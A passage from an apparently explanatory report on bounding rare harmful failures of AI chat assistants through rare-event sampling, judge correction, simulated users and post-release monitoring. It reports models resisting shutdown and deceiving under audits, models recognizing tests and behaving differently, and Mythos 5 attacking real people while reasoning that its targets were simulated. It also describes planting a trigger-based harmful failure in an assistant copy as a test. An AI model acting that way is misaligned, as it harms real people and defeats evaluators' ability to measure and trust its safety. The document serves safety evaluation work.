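| Dangerous medical advice | 30% | 93% | 17% | 19% |
| Strategic deception | 68% | 97% | 73% | 70% |
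| Resisting shutdown | 55% | 100% | 47% | 48% |
| Bringing up goblins (harmless control) | 12% | 96% | 11% | 12% |

BLOOM-WILT scored higher than the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. Both exceptions involved Gemma, which sometimes refused to encourage self-harm even when instructed to. The large gain for Qwen on self-harm remained when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the transcripts instead of the judge that had helped select them, with averages of 44% for the baseline and 94% for BLOOM-WILT.

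### Examples without probabilities

None of these percentages is a failure probability. An average score of 51% could mean that 46% of the transcripts scored 10 and the rest scored 1, or that all of them scored about 5. Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the score without any change in the model. If 10% of ordinary conversations showed a behavior, 57% of best-of-eight selections would show it.

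Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to match the score of a single reply from the altered model. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behavior, with a median of 48.5. The highest was for Qwen and self-harm, but the share of ordinary replies that encourage self-harm could be much higher than one in 898, because the rate can vary between scenarios. If it were 10% in half of the scenarios and 0.1% in the other half, the overall rate would be about one in 20. Matching an altered model that fails in 80% of scenarios would still take about 900 ordinary replies per scenario, because the safer half would need that many for enough of its scenarios to produce a failure.

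The token probabilities don't give a failure rate either. For Qwen and self-harm, the geometric mean token probability was 40% with BLOOM-WILT and 27.5% in the baseline. At those averages, a particular 100-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁶, respectively. The BLOOM-WILT replies are therefore individually more probable than the baseline ones. But the failure rate is the total probability of all harmful replies, which can be tiny if there are vastly more harmless ones.

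Skapars and Manino argue that examples are more useful to developers than probabilities. Developers can inspect an example to find what caused the failure, or use it to train the behavior out of the model or improve a monitor. This is a good argument when the aim is to repair a model. But a developer deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable still needs a rate. Yang and colleagues point out that finding an input that elicits a failure doesn't establish how often that failure occurs.

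### What a search must record

An adaptive search can support an estimate if the tester can calculate the weight of each failing conversation. Both the user's messages and the model's replies now come from altered distributions, so each turn contributes two ratios:

W = product over all turns of [P(u_t)/Q(u_t)] × [P(a_t)/Q(a_t)]

Here P(u_t) is the probability of the user's message under the user model, and P(a_t) is the probability of the reply under the original AI model. Q(u_t) and Q(a_t) are the probabilities of the same message and reply under the audit. All four depend on the conversation so far. The tester must record all four probabilities at every turn, along with the total number of conversations, and can then estimate the failure probability by ordinary importance sampling.

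Suppose two audits each run 100 three-turn conversations, and every conversation fails. In the first audit, each message and each reply is 10 times as probable as in ordinary use, so every conversation has a weight of 10⁻⁶. In the second, each is 100 times as probable, so every conversation has a weight of 10⁻¹². Both audits have a 100% success rate, but their estimated failure probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

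The auditor may still learn from earlier conversations. Each weighted result has an expected value of p if Q is the auditor's distribution when it wrote the message and that distribution could produce every message that leads to a failure. If the auditor first writes a private strategy, the tester can use the probability of the message given that strategy. But learning from earlier conversations means the conversations are no longer independent, so the tester can't use an interval formula that assumes they are.

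BLOOM-WILT would need several changes before its conversations could support such an estimate. The auditor is instructed to elicit the behavior, so the tester would first have to define a separate user model, including how often each scenario occurs in real use. The tester would also have to keep all the transcripts, because the selected ones are not an ordinary sample from the altered distribution.

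Excluding improbable tokens is also a problem because it makes some real failures impossible to sample. Suppose that at each position, tokens below the cutoff hold 1% of the ordinary probability. Only 0.2% of conversations with three 200-token replies would then avoid all such tokens. If the same were true of failing conversations, the estimate would be about 400 times too low. However, the cutoff hardly affects the search. The altered sampling alone raised Qwen's self-harm score to 99.6% without the cutoff and 99.5% with it.

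Combining the two distributions also makes probable tokens even more probable. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% under both the ordinary and the instructed model. At the strength used for Qwen and self-harm, the audit would choose the second token only 0.4% of the time, which gives it a weight of about 24. Multiplying many such weights would make the estimate very unstable. Skapars and Manino tested a version that offsets this effect with a higher sampling temperature, and the score was still 97.6%. That version would be a better proposal for importance sampling, although they didn't use it to estimate a failure rate.

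### From an example to a rate

Some searches give a lower bound directly. The nonprofit Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that elicit a given behavior. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it also calculates a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written criterion. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* adds that the technique samples from a separate proposal model.

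One way to get such a bound is to average the logarithms of the weights. Suppose every reply from a proposal fails, half of the replies have a weight of 10⁻⁴, and the other half have a weight of 10⁻⁸. The true failure probability is the average weight, 5 × 10⁻⁵. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 10⁻⁶, which Jensen's inequality guarantees can't exceed the true value. The logarithms vary much less than the weights, so a small sample can estimate their average more reliably. But a bound for a single prompt doesn't account for how often users write that prompt.

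A tester can also use the audit only to find a cause of failure, then measure the failure rate with a new test like C3LLM's. Suppose an audit finds that an assistant sometimes endorses a dangerous plan after a user asks it to stay in character in a story. The tester simulates 50 new conversations in which ordinary users make this request, and 10 of them fail, so the estimated rate is 20% (95% interval 10% to 34%). If one real conversation in 100,000 contains such a request, this cause adds about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability per conversation (range 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶). Any causes the audit missed would add to the total.

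## From an estimate to an upper bound for one in a million conversations

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in a million 50-turn conversations with its assistant end in harm. Even an estimate of 10⁻⁷ would not establish this, because the true probability could be higher. The developer needs a calibrated upper bound below 10⁻⁶, and it must hold for real users of the released product.

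### A lower bound is easy

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, done correctly, give estimates that are unbiased and never negative. These two properties are enough to get a lower bound on p, the failure probability per conversation. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average at most 1/k of the time. The estimate's average is p, so it reaches 20p in at most 5% of tests. Therefore, with 95% confidence, p is at least a twentieth of the estimate.

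Repeating the test tightens this bound. The chance that five independent estimates all reach 1.82p is at most (1/1.82)⁵, or 5%, so with 95% confidence, p is at least the smallest of the five divided by 1.82.

A lower bound can refute the developer's claim but can't support it. A single estimate above 2 × 10⁻⁵ would put p above 10⁻⁶, but like SCARCE's guarantee, the bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below p. For example, a method that runs one ordinary conversation and reports 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise is also unbiased, but if p is 10⁻⁶, it reports 0 in all but one test in a million.

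### Why the upper bound depends on the number of conversations

Suppose the tester draws N conversations independently from any proposal. All possible conversations can be divided into N/3 groups, each with a total probability of 3/N under the original system. The proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of 3/N or less under the proposal. If the failures are exactly the conversations in that group, p is 3/N, but the tester finds no failures with a probability of at least (1 − 3/N)^N, or about 5%.

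A method that reported a much lower bound after every clean test would be wrong too often. If each group has probability 2/N, the test has at least a 13.5% chance of missing the group it is least likely to sample. A "95%" bound below 2/N could therefore be wrong in 13.5% of tests, when it should be wrong in at most 5%. Without assumptions about where the failures lie, no proposal improves on the rule of three.

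Splitting and the cross-entropy method use earlier runs to choose later ones, so their runs are not independent. A similar argument still applies if nothing guarantees that the scores point toward the failures. N conversations can fall into at most N groups, so if there are N/0.95 equally probable groups, at least one has a 5% or greater chance of receiving none. The bound therefore can't be lower than about 0.95/N.

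Under the rule of three, the developer needs 3 million conversations without a failure, or 150 million replies, to support its claim. ChatGPT's users sent that many messages in about an hour and a half in mid-2025, so a large developer could probably run a test of that size. But a bound of one in a billion would require a thousand times as many conversations.

### What a lower ceiling has to assume

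A tester can get a tighter bound if the proposal is guaranteed to make every possible failure at least r times as likely as under the original system. A test of N conversations with no failures then limits the failure probability to 3/N under the proposal and 3/(rN) under the original system. If r is 1,000, a bound of one in a million takes 3,000 conversations. But r has to hold for failures that nobody has seen, so the tester can't measure it from the sample.

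| Method | Assumption needed for a bound well below 3/N |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The proposal makes every kind of failure much more common |
| Multilevel splitting and subset simulation | Every kind of failure develops through the levels, and the score rises along the way |
| Cross-entropy method | The parameters include every cause of failure, and near-failures have the same causes as real ones |
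| Extrapolation | Every kind of failure follows the measured trend all the way to the tested model |
| Estimates from activations | The fitted distribution is accurate far out in its tail |
| Surrogate score with a correction | Precision and recall are the same in real use as in the labeled data |

Some upper bounds for importance sampling avoid such assumptions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for control systems such as cruise control. The tester draws a share α of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). For conversations, this limit would hold at any length, despite the usual growth of weight variance from turn to turn. With confidence 1 − β,

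p ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here m is the average weight of the runs, counting each safe run as 0, and V is the variance of the same numbers.

If no run fails, m and V are both zero and only the last term remains. At 95% confidence with α = 0.5, that term is about 17/N, so the developer would need 17 million conversations without a failure instead of 3 million. The last term doesn't shrink when failures occur, so even an excellent proposal gives a tighter bound than direct sampling only if a direct test of the same size would find more than about a hundred failures. Failures were common enough in the cruise-control test that the bound approached the true probability faster than the direct bound did.

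*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that took part in this research, stresses that the guarantee holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are the right ones. For conversations, the judge, the simulated users and the model's behavior under test can all cause these requirements to fail.

### When the judge is wrong

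Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one safe conversation in 10,000. The judge then flags 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ of all conversations, and 99% of the flags are false. A perfect rare-event method would estimate this flag rate rather than p. If the judge checks each of the 50 replies separately and wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it flags about one safe conversation in 200.

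Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct for errors in medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. For failures, the correction is

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of failures the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe conversations it flags. Testers estimate both from a sample that people labeled.

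When failures are rare, correcting for false positives means subtracting the false-positive rate from a flag rate that is nearly equal to it. If the true false-positive rate is 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ but the labels give 0.99 × 10⁻⁴, the corrected failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the true value of 10⁻⁶. Measuring the false-positive rate with a 1% relative error requires about 10,000 false flags, which means labeling about 100 million conversations.

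*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Its main example uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With a limit of 10⁻⁶ and the judge described above, the paper's formula requires about 270 million labeled safe conversations to give even a perfectly safe model a 50% chance of passing.

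Limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range makes the estimates steadier. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive that range from the human labels and report up to about 9% lower mean squared error, or 30% when they also group answers by the judge's confidence. But if the judge flags none of 1,000 labeled safe conversations, their 75% range for the false-positive rate still extends to about 0.2%, which is 2,000 times the failure rate in the developer's claim.

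The judge's error rates can also change with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting one model's results with another model's error rates can reverse which model looks better. In our example, if the false-positive rate rose from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with a new model, the old correction would overestimate p by 2 × 10⁻⁵.

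Having people read only the flagged conversations takes much less work. A direct test of 3 million conversations would produce about 300 false flags, few enough to check them all. A rare-event method can produce many more flags, of which only 1% by weight are real. Estimating that share with a 10% relative error takes about 9,900 reviews if the weights are equal, far fewer than 100 million.

Reading the flagged conversations doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, a test of 3 million conversations that finds no failures gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the judge catches all of 20 known failures, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 86% of such failures. This applies to the developer's test only if the 20 examples are representative of the failures that would occur in it.

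People could instead read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but finding no failures in 1,000 of them only limits the rate of missed failures to 3 in 1,000. Without an assumption about what the judge misses, the bound depends on how many conversations people read, no matter how many the judge reads. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how often a monitor missed cheating by testing it on manually identified examples. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower-bound estimates.

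### Users the simulation leaves out

If the user model omits 0.1% of users, and 1% of their conversations fail, these users add 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, which is ten times the developer's limit even if the assistant never fails with anyone else. If the developer knows nothing about the omitted users' failure rate, it can ignore them only if they account for less than one conversation in a million.

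Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to each other. They gave most of their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting.

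The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. On task success alone, though, the best simulators differed from people only slightly more than the groups of people differed from one another. The index compares averages across the population, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a simulator produces users as rare as one in a thousand.

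The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group.

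The errors went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of the US participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. Part of the mismatch between simulated and real rates arises because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Still, a developer can't correct for simulated users by multiplying every rate by the same factor, and a rate of zero in simulation may be above zero with real people.

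These tests measured success at shopping and travel tasks, and many participants were paid to play a role, so we can't tell from the results how much simulation changes the rate of serious harm. A simulated user who agrees politely and leaves when the task is done is a poor substitute for a real one when studying failures like the Brooks case, in which the user kept returning for three weeks.

### Models that recognize a test

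A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a simulated conversation as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked it to tell tests from ordinary use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases during alignment tests and 0.018% in real use.

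A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI testing in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this awareness inside the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report includes little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

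Let g be the share of simulated conversations that the model recognizes as tests. The measured failure rate is then

g × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − g) × (failure rate when it does not)

If the model never fails when it suspects a test, and g is 80%, the measured rate is a fifth of the rate in real use. If g is 99%, it is a hundredth. This assumes the model is equally likely to suspect a test in dangerous and harmless conversations. If it suspects a test in every dangerous one, it never fails in them during testing, however often it would fail in them in real use. Importance weights don't correct for this, because they convert the results back to the original model's behavior in the same artificial conversation.

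Recognizing a test can also make a model fail more often. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning suggests that it believes the situation is simulated.

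These errors can add up to more than the sampling error. Suppose the developer finds no failures in 3 million simulated conversations, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁶. If the judge catches only 86% of failures, the bound rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the model also recognizes 80% of the tests and never fails in them, it rises to 5.8 × 10⁻⁶. Adding 10⁻⁵ for the omitted users gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, sixteen times the developer's limit. The last two adjustments are assumptions, and the developer would need separate evidence for them.

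### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid simulated users by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. This also makes the model less likely to classify the conversation as a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same share as it did of real conversations.

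The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Replaying predicted the rate better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half between releases. Across all 20 kinds, it was no better on average. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to separate errors in the test environment from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have fallen from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

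A developer could replay one random turn from each of many real 50-turn conversations, leaving out any that had already failed before that turn. The average failure rate per reply, multiplied by 50, approximates p. If N replays produce no failures, the bound on p is 50 × 3/N, so supporting the developer's claim requires 150 million replays, the same number of replies as in 3 million complete conversations.

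OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, one 50-turn conversation in 4,000 would fail. Replaying a conversation also keeps the older model's earlier replies, so if the new model tends to encourage a user's delusion a little more at every turn, replaying one turn at a time misses the cumulative effect. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were studying ordinary misbehavior.

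Outside testers can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use 95% of the time. But about two-thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages, so WildChat provides little evidence about conversations of fifty turns. The errors were also much larger for misbehavior involving agents and tools.

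### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can monitor real conversations and no longer needs a simulated user or an artificial setting. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the 3 million conversations needed for the bound contain three failures on average, and real people experience them. Releasing the model to a small share of users first limits the harm if the rate is much higher, but those users must resemble everyone else for the measured rate to apply more widely.

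Monitoring still depends on the judge, and it can leave out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's release period than between successive models. They warn that changes such as updates to the model's instructions could explain some of this variation. A bound from one month may therefore not hold in the next.

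### Planting failures at a known rate

Before trusting a method, the developer can test it on failures planted at a known rate. For example, an engineer could modify a copy of the assistant so that it gives a harmful reply whenever three details have appeared in the conversation. If each detail appears independently in 1% of simulated conversations, the planted failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The testers, who don't know which details trigger the failure, then run their method and report an upper bound, which is wrong if it is below 10⁻⁶.

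One planted failure isn't enough to check a 95% bound. Even if the method is right for 20 out of 20 independently chosen failures, it could still be wrong up to 14% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it is right at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes out of 59. The failures should also be varied, including sudden and gradual ones. But engineers can plant only the kinds of failure they think of, and those may be easier to find than the rest.

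The same approach can test the judge. The developer can insert known harmful conversations among ordinary ones and count how many the judge flags.

### The limits of reliability testing

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates required of software such as aircraft flight controls. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

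Butler and Finelli also rejected the common shortcut of running several separately written versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying is correct only if the versions fail independently, which testing cannot practically establish at such low rates. AI developers face the same problem when they combine safeguards. If a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000 and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, multiplying gives one in a million. But an obscure wording that gets past the model's training may also get past the filter. If the filter misses a tenth of the harmful answers that the model actually gives, a harmful answer gets through in one conversation in 10,000.

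Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what we can infer about a system's future from a failure-free record. If we start with little knowledge of a system and it runs for a certain time without failing, its chance of running that long again without failing is only about 50%. For conversations, if we initially treat all values of p as equally plausible, the chance that the next M conversations are safe after N safe ones is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). After 3 million safe conversations, the chance is 50% for the next 3 million but only about 6% for the next 50 million. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also define reliability by future failure-free use, but they consider a set of starting assumptions and report a range.

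One failure in a million conversations is a far easier target than one in a billion hours of flight, but a chatbot used by a billion people has many more chances to fail. By the binomial formula, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a year of use has at least a 95% chance of no catastrophe needs about 58 years' worth of conversations without a catastrophe, regardless of the number of conversations per year.

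OpenAI has released forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared them with the rates after release. Anthropic reports the share of audit transcripts that exceed a given score. Neither gives an upper bound on the probability that a whole conversation ends in harm. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterward. They add that even this method would be insufficient if a new model's abilities create risks that older conversations don't bring out.
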